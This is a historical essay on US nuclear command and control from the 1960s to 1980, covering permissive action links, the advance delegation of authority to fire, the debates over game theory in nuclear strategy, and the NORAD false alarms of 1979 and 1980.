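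The committee was just as uneasy about the officers. Their work was waiting to turn a switch, and "the well done job is doing nothing". People calculating the risk usually assumed that one person's breakdown was unrelated to another's. The committee doubted that this held for people living in the same conditions, and pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tended to come in spurts.

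The committee preferred to put at least one person beside each silo with a switch that cut the power to the missile's igniter. The Air Force estimated that this would double the cost of operating the missile over five years. The committee settled for a launch-enable system, a separate set of switches in the control centres. A missile would not respond to a launch command until an officer had enabled it. The system also allowed the crew to fire some missiles and keep others.

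The designers then decided that the missile should become enabled if an explosion cut the enabling line, because otherwise one explosion could disable ten missiles. An enabled missile would still need a launch command, but the designers had put the "always" requirement ahead of the "never" requirement that the device was built to meet.

The committee wanted the first squadrons to have the new system immediately and each missile to store up to six targets instead of one. It also saw that nobody had explained how a president was supposed to choose among so many options during an attack, and that more wiring would not solve this problem.

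The National Park Service reports that the Air Force redesigned the control system so that crews could switch targets and fire missiles selectively. It also moved the emergency generators underground. The original generators were exposed, and without them a control centre could have run for only six hours. The new requirement was nine weeks, because missiles held in reserve would be useless if their power failed on the first day. Construction at the first two bases was too far advanced for the change, so the third, at Minot in North Dakota, was the first to get buried generators.

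Fletcher's committee had warned that the period between the first missile and the fiftieth would be "extremely dangerous", because several safeguards needed a complete squadron. The Air Force rushed its first Minutemen onto alert in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis, with only one control centre ready.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

In Europe the worry was about who physically held the weapons. American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons, but allied aircraft and missiles were to deliver many of them. The subject was already sensitive in February 1960. The morning after Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy discussed it in secret, a New York newspaper printed an obviously well-informed story, according to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*.

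The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said in a hearing record that its interest in locks began in 1960, when it asked Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, and John Foster of the Livermore laboratory to look into them. That November and December, committee members led by Representative Chet Holifield inspected NATO bases, and Agnew went with them. He later described allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American with a rifle. Agnew wondered what the sentry was supposed to do if the pilots took off. After the tour, the committee members recommended electronic devices to the president.

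Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, paused further weapons shipments to the allies until plans for locks were under way. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether the existing arrangements "actually conformed to law". By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume the shipments, and officials explained the decision to Holifield at the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

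Jerome Wiesner, now Kennedy's science adviser, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May, which the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes. He listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

| Purpose | Wiesner's view |
|---|---|
| Stop one psychotic individual | Existing measures partly did this, and a lock would probably be decisive |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside the scope of his review |
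| Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle | A lock would certainly deter this |
| Make a stolen weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power | Not fully possible until weapons could destroy themselves when someone tampered with them |

The permissive action link, or PAL, was at first an electromechanical lock that kept a weapon from working until the lock received a preset number. Some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs for several short-range weapons would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no similar protection to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that troops would fire from near the front line.

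On 6 June Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, which covered weapons for both American and allied forces in NATO, including those in Britain and on naval aircraft in European waters. He was therefore guarding against his own troops as well as his allies'. The programme was to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The narrowest option could have been ready by June 1963, but it would have covered only weapons assigned to allied forces, excluding British systems based in Britain. In March 1963 the project received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

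### Why the military resisted

The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier, and they cared more about readiness. A unit about to be overrun might have only a few minutes to get the unlocking code and fire. Officials changed the lock's name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, hoping it would sound less restrictive.

There was also a respectable case that procedures were enough. A task force under General Partridge, the former air-defence commander, found that safeguards for weapons under American control were adequate, though it wanted more protection against the seizure of those assigned to allies. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* records that units had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Kennedy that the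 task force had not concentrated on the weapons' security. Orders also offered little protection against the people Wiesner had in mind, because they would disobey them.

Wiesner told the Joint Chiefs that the number that opened the lock could be sent wherever an order to fire could be sent. In an emergency, headquarters could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as before the locks. The reply was sensible, but once the officer had the number, the lock would no longer restrain him, though it would still hinder a thief or an ally.

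Kennedy's order left out SAC's bombers, the Polaris submarines and Minuteman, so a short-range rocket in West Germany might have a lock while a B-52 carrying far larger bombs had none. SAC's chain of command was entirely American, which answered the fear of an ally seizing a weapon but not the fear of a rogue crew. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready.

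SAC may not have taken coded switches very seriously even after it got them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code.

### The instructions Kennedy left in place

Locks could stop a commander from firing, but whether he was allowed to fire depended on Eisenhower's advance instructions. Bundy warned Kennedy about these instructions on 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration. He feared that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president, according to the National Security Archive, which quotes the warning. The instructions nevertheless stayed in force through the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

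McNamara had turned against them by January 1963. He told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended the updated version that Johnson approved. The records released in 1998 do not include his reasons for changing his mind. Perhaps he had no better answer to who would retaliate if Washington were destroyed.

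Bundy summarised the rules for Johnson that September. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets high in the atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or submarines about to fire. In other cases they first had to "make every effort" to reach the president or a successor, as far as was consistent with preserving their own forces, which left much to the judgement of a commander under attack.

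### Red Alert, Fail-Safe and Hook's reply

Novelists had been asking the same questions in public. Peter George, a Royal Air Force officer, wrote *Red Alert* (1958), in which a dying American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union under a plan meant for retaliation after Washington has been destroyed. Only the general knows the code that would recall them. Schelling admired the book and discussed it in his 1960 article on accidental war.

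In *Fail-Safe* (1962), by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an electrical fault rather than a general causes the attack. An off-course airliner triggers an alert, SAC's bombers fly to their turning points, and a failed component sends one group a false order to continue to Moscow. Jamming blocks the recall until the bombers pass the point after which their crews are trained to ignore spoken orders. The president can prevent a general war only by having an American bomber destroy New York. The *Saturday Evening Post* brought the novel a very large audience by serialising it in October 1962, during the Cuban crisis. George sued for plagiarism, and the parties settled.

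Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University and a strong anti-communist, replied with a pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). His main factual point was that people rather than a machine gave the order to attack, and that under positive control a breakdown should bring the bombers home. He also objected to the suggestion that accidental war was inevitable, and feared that this belief would turn the public against the deterrent.

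Hook was right that an accident can be possible without being inevitable. A risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident in a century, while a risk of one in a million a year gives a chance of only 0.01 per cent. But nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth, and Fletcher's committee had already told the Air Force in secret that very small calculated risks deserved little trust.

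### Dr. Strangelove and the Air Force

Stanley Kubrick bought the rights to *Red Alert* and made it into a comedy after finding that its situations kept turning into jokes. In *Dr. Strangelove*, released in January 1964, General Jack D. Ripper attacks because he believes communists are poisoning Americans through fluoridated water. The president protests that only he can order the use of nuclear weapons. His chief general reminds him that he approved an emergency plan allowing a lower commander to retaliate if an attack disrupted the chain of command. One bomber gets through and sets off a doomsday machine that the Soviet leader had planned to announce the following Monday.

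The film opens with a notice giving the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent the events depicted. A similar notice appears at the end of the film of *Fail-Safe*, which came out that October. The Air Force also made its own documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to show how firmly the president controlled the bombers, but apparently never showed the film to the public.

The declassified record supports some of what the novels and films depicted:

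| Event in the fiction | What the records show |
|---|---|
| A base commander orders an attack without the president | Advance authority existed, but the released papers give it to much more senior commanders, and only in stated emergencies |
| A president discovers an exception to his sole control | The exception was real, but Kennedy and Johnson both knew about it |
| A fault sends bombers a false order to attack | There is no known case, and positive control made it unlikely |
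| Bombers miss their recall | This was possible, since a recall worked only if the crew heard it |
| Nothing on the bomb stops a determined crew | Broadly true of SAC's bombers at the time, which had no coded locks |
| A secret machine destroys the world | No country is known to have built one |

*Dr. Strangelove* was therefore most accurate in a scene that audiences could easily have taken for satire. *Fail-Safe* was less plausible about bombers, although Fletcher's committee had found "a dangerous defect" in the system for alerting SAC's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force study does not explain the defect and presumes that headquarters was correcting it. A plot about an electrical fault would have been more plausible with the early Minuteman, which no crew could recall after launch.

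### Goldwater and the president's denial

In October 1963 Senator Barry Goldwater, who was preparing to run for president, said the United States could bring home at least a third of its troops in Europe if NATO commanders had the power to use tactical nuclear weapons in an emergency. Reporters took this to mean officers in the field. Goldwater insisted he had meant only NATO's supreme commander, always an American general, but his opponents used the remark to portray him as reckless. During the 1964 campaign he said commanders already had some such authority.

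Goldwater was substantially right. The American commander in Europe, who was also NATO's supreme commander, held one of Eisenhower's conditional authorisations. Relying on such authority to replace troops would have made early nuclear use more likely, but voters could not judge the proposal properly while the government was hiding how much of it was already policy.

Johnson answered in a speech in Seattle on 16 September 1964 that the president alone was responsible for controlling the weapons. Six months earlier he had approved the latest version of the advance instructions, which few of his listeners would have guessed existed. He might have defended his statement by arguing that the instructions were themselves a president's decision.

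Bundy saw the risk, because Eisenhower knew the truth and belonged to Goldwater's party. On 22 September he advised Johnson to make a statement about the advance authority in case Eisenhower brought "charges of deception". Johnson did not correct the record, and the documents that contradicted him stayed secret until the 1990s.

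## Critics of game theory and simulation in nuclear strategy, and the replies, 1958–1968

Eisenhower's advance instructions and the nuclear war plan were secret, so scholars who distrusted nuclear strategy had to base their criticism on what strategists published. By 1962, Kahn, Schelling, Wohlstetter and others had published many books and articles that used estimates, scenarios and imaginary games to reason about nuclear war.

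Critics of the nuclear strategists often failed to distinguish between game theory, war games and systems analysis. Systems analysis compares the cost and performance of different forces, such as bombers based near the enemy and bombers based at home. An objection to one of the three methods may not apply to the others, and much of the dispute was about which of them the strategists actually used.

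### Numbers without a war behind them

P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist, had organised operational research, the scientific study of military operations, during the Second World War. In 1961 he wrote that the influence of game theory had been "almost wholly detrimental" (quoted in O'Neill, 1990, *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*). He reasoned that investors and card players would have seized on the theory if it had any practical use. They had not, so he thought it must be useless for war, which is far more complicated.

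That was a weak argument, because a theory can be sound and still need more arithmetic than anyone can do during a card game. Serious poker players took up game theory decades later, when computers could do the calculations. But poker, unlike nuclear strategy, has fixed rules and stakes whose value everyone knows.

Operational researchers could compare tactics using records of real operations, but nobody could do this for nuclear war. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, recalls that British and American doctrine once held that bombers needed no fighter escort. Late in 1942, researchers with the US Eighth Air Force found that unescorted bombers suffered seven times the losses of fully escorted ones.

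Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, distrusted the new analysts for similar reasons. He wrote *Limitations to human judgment and control* for a conference in Paris in 1961, and *Foreign Affairs* published his article *Judgment and control in modern warfare* in January 1962. The New York Times' *U.S. defense trends bring warning* (1962) reported his fear that "unwisely used operational analysis" could lead to disaster. He did not want to leave everything to military instinct either, and the Daily Express' *Don't leave A-decision to generals* (1961) reported his warning about giving NATO generals control of tactical nuclear weapons. The Washington Post's *What price glory in computer war?* (1962) reported that the article had prompted policy-makers in Washington to discuss what part machines should play in controlling a future war.

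In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), the political scientist Philip Green, who later attacked the strategists in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966), examined Kahn's figures. He found that Kahn's estimates of deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and that Kahn hardly ever repeated a figure and gave almost no sources. Kahn relied on a RAND study of civil defence that had looked at radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties separately. Kahn admitted that the study had not examined how these would interact, and that he had some doubts about a country's ability to handle them all at once.

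The omission matters. If a country has a 90 per cent chance of coping with each of the three problems alone, and the chances are independent, it has only a 73 per cent chance of coping with all of them. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since sick people cannot rebuild power stations, so the real figure could be much lower.

Kahn had already defended his use of numbers in *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage that John Wohlstetter reprints, he agreed that people were right to be suspicious of calculations but denied that arguments without numbers were less misleading. With a number, the reader at least knows what the writer means. The wide range of death estimates is also less damning than Green made it sound, because different attacks would kill very different numbers of people. Green's complaint about missing sources is harder to answer, because readers could not check how Kahn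 had reached any particular figure.

Albert Wohlstetter had a better defence, which was to accept that analysts could not remove uncertainty and to resolve doubtful points in favour of the option he expected to lose. If that option still lost badly, errors in the estimates probably did not matter. In his RAND studies of bomber bases in the 1950s, the cheapest arrangement against a moderate Soviet attack was to keep the bombers in the United States and refuel them at ground stations on the way. Basing them overseas cost about 50 per cent more for the same performance, and using bases at intermediate distances cost nearly three times as much. The US-based system would still have been the cheapest if it had cost 30 per cent more than he estimated.

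Such analysis works best when a few measurable quantities settle the result. Wohlstetter thought analysts could predict fairly easily what 50 or 100 accurate missiles would do to France's ten or so bomber bases. He knew of no convincing analysis of a war between large armies, where morale, training and terrain matter so much. By his count, Israel faced odds of nearly four to one in combat aircraft in 1967 and won. He found it paradoxical that analysts could predict some wars that had never happened better than the kind people had fought for centuries.

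Other defenders of simulation also made fairly modest claims for it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Validity War Game Analysis* (1966) lists among the limits of war games the subjective judgements of programmers and umpires and a shortage of facts about combat. It recommends gaming mainly as an orderly way to store data, do routine sums and organise one's thinking. Critics' own claims about quantities were not always careful. Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that nobody could quantify the chance of a war by mistake, but also that it would grow in the same geometric progression as the weapons. The Spectator's reviewer (1968) thought the material in Andrew Wilson's critical history of war gaming, *The Bomb and the Computer*, did not support Wilson's hostility to gaming.

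Blackett and Green had the stronger argument about the consequences of a nuclear war, for which there were no data, but they did not show that it was useless to calculate whether a bomber base could survive an attack.

### Values and the prisoner's dilemma

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist at the University of Michigan, knew game theory well and admired it, but complained that strategists expected too much from it. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) he distinguished fights, in which opponents simply react to each other, from games, in which each tries to outwit the other, and debates, in which each tries to change the other's mind. Quotable Math's *On Game Theory VI* (2025) reproduces a passage from 1962 in which he credits game theory with raising conflicts from fights to games, where the intellect has a chance to work.

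Rapoport used a game called the prisoner's dilemma to question nuclear deterrence, as Simpson describes. The game is named after a story in which police question two prisoners separately. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The same structure can describe disarmament. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to the Soviet Union.

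| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Soviet Union disarms, the United States gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. Arming is better either way. The Soviet Union faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1, although both would get 3 if they disarmed. Minimax also recommends arming, because it guarantees at least 1. In the zero-sum game about guarding bomber bases, caution could not lead to a result that was worse for both sides than another, because any gain for one side was a loss for the other.

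This predicament is worse than the one in Schelling's model of surprise attack, where two governments that trusted each other would both hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that is certain the other will disarm still does better by arming. But this difference depends on the payoff for arming alone. If that payoff is only 2, perhaps because hidden bombs would bring little advantage, a government does better by disarming when it puts the chance of the other side disarming above 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, disarming is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and arming is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6.

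Somebody has to decide whether that number is 2 or 4. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book established game theory, assigned such values by giving a person's best outcome a 1 and the worst a 0. If the person is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best and a 10 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 0.9. The method is reasonable for choosing an insurance policy, but in nuclear strategy a president would have to name the exact risk of national destruction he would run to keep West Berlin, and analysts would need Soviet leaders to answer the same question. Green accepted that this was possible in theory but saw no reason to believe anyone could do it for national survival.

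Repeating the game can change the advice. A government could disarm in the first round and then copy the other side's previous move in each later round. With the original values, two governments following this rule have no reason to depart from it as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Rapoport later entered the rule, called Tit for Tat, in two computer tournaments and won both. The rule suits a long series of arms decisions much better than a surprise attack, after which there might be no next round.

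Many games that are not zero-sum have no single solution. To see how people cope with this, Schelling asked pairs of volunteers to divide $100 into two piles without talking to each other. They kept their shares if their divisions matched and got nothing otherwise. Formal theory gave them no reason to prefer one division to another, but most chose 50–50. Schelling suggested that hostile governments might settle on similarly obvious limits, such as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them.

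Green thought the experiment proved very little about the Cold War. The volunteers shared a culture, risked almost nothing and had no quarrel with one another. The psychologist Morton Deutsch's experiments came closer to real hostility, and his subjects found it much harder to agree. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about the Soviet Union from the volunteers' behaviour. Still, in the wars of the following decades the nuclear powers did keep to the line Schelling had pointed out, though fear of retaliation may explain this as well as the line's obviousness does.

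### How little game theory the strategists used

Wohlstetter replied to critics of game theory that, contrary to what he called current legend, his kind of study had made "little or no use" of it. Most of the evidence supports him. O'Neill cites a survey that found only two mathematicians among 177 nuclear strategists outside government. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had founded, estimated in 1965 that its reports would fill twenty feet of shelf, and that he could count on one hand the pages discussing any game theory concept. He added that strategists used gaming a great deal, but not game theory.

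RAND applied game theory to tactical problems such as air defence, but O'Neill found almost no game models of grand strategy from the period. Many supposed examples assumed a probability for each enemy move and picked the choice with the best average result. Game theorists had invented their methods to avoid such assumptions. Even the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, came from the critics. Bertrand Russell used it as an analogy for the arms race, and Rapoport put it into its familiar mathematical form in 1965, after the main ideas of nuclear strategy were in place.

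But critics had some basis for the connection. Morgenstern claimed in *The Question of National Defense* (1959) that game theory had produced rules "directly applicable to military problems", and Green quoted him. According to *Explaining the Long Peace*, by 1961 Morgenstern was among the game theorists who objected to how strategists used the theory.

The reply also missed Rapoport's main point. *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) argued that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that reasoning from first principles could solve nuclear dilemmas. As O'Neill notes, this argument did not depend on strategists having used game theory much, so counting the equations in their work cannot refute it. The argument is also difficult to prove, since officials might have trusted confident experts who knew no game theory.

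Tomas Rangil (2006) writes that Rapoport and Schelling both thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory contained too little psychology and sociology to describe real conflicts, and that their later disagreements partly reflected different attitudes to the militarisation of American society. Wiener had also objected to the theory's assumption of a perfect opponent. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling conceded that he had been mistaken to hope that game theory would turn towards practical applications. He had more success with the simpler idea that conflict and common interest could be inseparable parts of the same situation. One scholar who had worked on nuclear strategy for years told Schelling that he had never understood this until he read the book.

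### Calm talk about mass killing

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, had an objection to Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* that better numbers would not have answered. In a 1961 review quoted by the Washington Examiner, he called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" and asked whether Kahn really existed. Others read the book differently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963), the physicist Ralph Lapp classed Kahn among the supporters of disarmament. The critic Norman Podhoretz, quoted in Reason's *On Herman Kahn*, said he would use Kahn's books to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror gave no security.

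Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, answered that people were punishing the messenger. He pointed out that Victorian England's refusal to discuss forced prostitution had helped the trade continue. He was tempted to ask people who complained of icy rationality whether they would prefer "a warm, human error". He wrote that nobody expects a surgeon to think about the patient's children during an operation, or a textbook to describe a tumour as deplorable.

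The comparison with surgery is a good defence of Kahn's detachment, but it does not settle whether the work was right. A surgeon operates for the patient's benefit and normally with consent, whereas many of the people in Kahn's calculations were foreign civilians who had not consented. Reviewing one of his later books in The New York Review of Books, a critic thought Kahn's loose vocabulary had made him seem callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional.

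*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, offers some evidence of how calm language affected the people who used it at work. It found that RAND analysts rarely discussed ethics, but that moral judgements came up in the mid-1950s when members of the Social Science Division played the Cold War Game, in which people acted out the decisions. This counts against the picture of RAND analysts as Dr. Strangeloves. It is also a reason to worry about replacing such games with computer models, which remove the players who could refuse to order an attack.

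The sociologist C. Wright Mills was more concerned with officials than with writers. In *The Causes of World War Three* (1958) he described "crackpot realists", leaders who prided themselves on being practical while drifting towards catastrophe. He found them in both the United States and the Soviet Union, as an extract in Fabius Maximus' *A great sociologist explains the logic of our wars* (2015) shows. Mills thought some of them preferred a disaster they could picture to endless anxiety.

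Mills expected a devastating nuclear war. Sociological Eye (2020) calls his analysis realistic and says that sixty years of peace between the nuclear powers now need explaining. That peace is stronger evidence against a high risk of war than against a moderate one. If the chance of war were 5 per cent each year, the chance of sixty years without one would be under 5 per cent, but if it were 1 per cent each year, the chance would be about 55 per cent.

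The practical disagreement was over limited nuclear war. Kahn wanted governments to think about wars smaller than an all-out "spasm", including an exchange of single cities that one side might stop. Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, mocked the civil defence assumptions that made such wars survivable, saying that casualties would be very low if everyone first moved to the Moon. But if an all-out war would kill 200 million people and a limited one 20 million, planning for the limited war saves lives on average unless it makes war more than ten times as likely. Nobody could measure the increase in likelihood. Kahn evidently thought it would be smaller than that, while his critics feared that leaders might start a war they could imagine surviving.

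### Politics inside the analysis

Green's strongest charge was that the analysis hid political choices. A writer who assumes that only the things deterrence protects are worth valuing can easily conclude that deterrence is rational. Green complained that Kahn treated civil defence as a serious option but showed nothing but contempt for disarmament and surrender. The public then heard that science favoured one policy, and people who wanted another looked ignorant or biased.

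Deterrence also needed leaders in every nuclear power to act rationally most of the time. Green doubted they would, because a series of steps in a crisis might each look sensible in the short run and still end in war. Kahn replied that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safety system for an insane asylum without assuming that the inmates are rational. The analogy fits a lock or a two-person rule, but it fits deterrence less well, because deterrence works only if the people it is meant to restrain respond to the threat.

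Wohlstetter denied that his method served fixed purposes. Governments have several goals that partly conflict, he wrote, and a good study often changes the goals it began with. He answered the charge that the method was tied to the "power structure" by saying that revolutionaries could use it too, though no sponsor would welcome a study recommending its own violent overthrow. Green knew of one opponent of the arms race, J. David Singer, who had borrowed the strategists' way of reasoning, but he thought Singer had made a better case against disarmament than for it.

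Kahn had in fact given a reason for rejecting total disarmament, which was that a country could easily hide hundreds of bombs and would have an enormous advantage if the agreement broke down. In prisoner's dilemma terms, he was claiming that arming alone had a high value. Green was right that this claim required a political judgement about what the cheating country would do with the bombs.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States take a series of small conciliatory steps, such as stopping its nuclear tests, and announce each one in advance, without endangering its ability to strike back. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* rejected the proposal for assuming that Soviet leaders also wanted to reduce the danger of war, and cited Soviet conduct in Iran, Czechoslovakia and Berlin against that assumption. Neither side settled the question by calculation. In June 1963, three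 months after the article appeared, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. One success does not prove Osgood's theory, but it shows that the case against it was too confident.

Surprisingly, Green and Kahn agreed that ordinary citizens could understand the main questions. Kahn thought citizens could debate many of them about as well without secret information as with it. The 1964 dispute between Goldwater and Johnson showed that he was too optimistic about at least one question, who could order a nuclear attack.

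### Agreement against automatic response

The strategists were closer to their critics on firing without time for judgement than either group usually admitted. Zuckerman worried about the limits of human control, and Goldstein and Miller thought the main danger was fallible people handling such powerful weapons. Kahn warned against relying solely on quick reaction and against forces that looked "trigger-happy", which might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking first. He wanted every nuclear power to accept large costs and some loss of military effectiveness to make accidents less likely. Schelling had likewise asked for forces that could wait before firing.

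Many critics wanted fewer weapons and a settlement with the Soviet Union, while the strategists wanted weapons that could survive an attack, which meant spending more on them. Critics could reasonably object that each improvement gave the other side a reason to improve its own weapons.

Wohlstetter had recommended shelters and moving launchers partly to reduce the chance of "a fast and irrevocable response to a false alarm". But he knew that this protection would not last. The RAND study that proposed hardened shelters in 1954 also predicted that they would be inadequate after the 1960s, when missiles would be accurate enough to destroy them.

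## Computer errors, launch on warning and the Soviet Perimeter system, 1966–1991

Soviet missiles became more accurate in the 1970s, much as RAND had predicted, and American planners began to fear that a surprise attack could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. This revived the case for launching on warning, which McNamara had rejected in 1962.

Launch on warning became more practical in the early 1970s, when the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program began to give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles. The National Security Archive calls the ability to launch on warning "rudimentary" with BMEWS and more robust with the satellites. By the late 1970s launch on warning was a feature of American strategy, according to the Archive's *The “Launch on Warning” Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019). Bruce Blair thought that building it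 into the war plan weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that a nuclear attack was in progress or had already happened.

The president could still wait, but even with the satellites he would have at most half an hour to assess a warning and act on it. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that launching on warning was technically possible. He feared what would happen after a false alarm or a small or accidental Soviet attack, as Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* recounts.

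### A simulated attack on live screens

By 1979 warnings went to four command posts: NORAD's in Colorado, SAC's near Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. If a report needed checking, their duty officers held a conference call. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater counted these calls in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

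| Type of call | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Routine | 3,703 |
| About a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 |

None of the four threat assessment conferences concerned an attack, so a rule of firing whenever one met could have started a nuclear war on four occasions in eight months. One conference followed a training exercise in March 1980 in which the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Another followed an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a falling rocket body registered on a radar in Oregon as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022),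 the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the computers automatically sent it to the other command posts. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described the next few minutes in a report to Carter that Odom forwarded with his memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They could see this because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD.

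Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but that is the time until NORAD gave its formal assessment, which may explain the difference.

Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president or the defense secretary on board. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's version is probably more accurate because, although he wanted to reassure the president, he was writing in secret to someone who could have checked.

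NORAD had been testing software on its new computers when test data reached the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but nobody established how the data got there. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, admitted in a letter published by the National Security Archive that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received the money.

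The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the American reply called it "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, was more worried by American complacency about false alerts. The Soviet complaint may well have served as propaganda and also been sincere, since an American alert could set off a Soviet one.

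### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared them apparently began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the display in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody ordered an alert. The next failure, early on 3 June, lasted much longer. Most of these times come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter.

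| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles |
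| Over the next 20 minutes | The duty officer called a conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 minutes | SAC ended its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. The president's emergency aircraft taxied into position and waited, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

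Officers suspected an error almost from the start because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the command posts' displays showed different attacks. Even so, the formal procedure took slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. NORAD could not see the false numbers because its display received data by another route and no screen showed what it was sending to others.

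NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again to find the fault. It also installed a program meant to catch the error, but on the afternoon of 6 June SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again. Odom notes in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the president's emergency aircraft did not move this time. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

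The investigators blamed the chip, though a stray 2 does not obviously explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the six that the Pentagon's display showed on 6 June. Brown later told Carter that tests could not make the chip fail again. The most useful repairs did not depend on identifying the exact cause. NORAD removed missile counts from the routine messages and added a display of what it was transmitting. SAC would no longer raise its alert until NORAD had expressed some confidence in the warning or SAC had received direct sensor data (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980).

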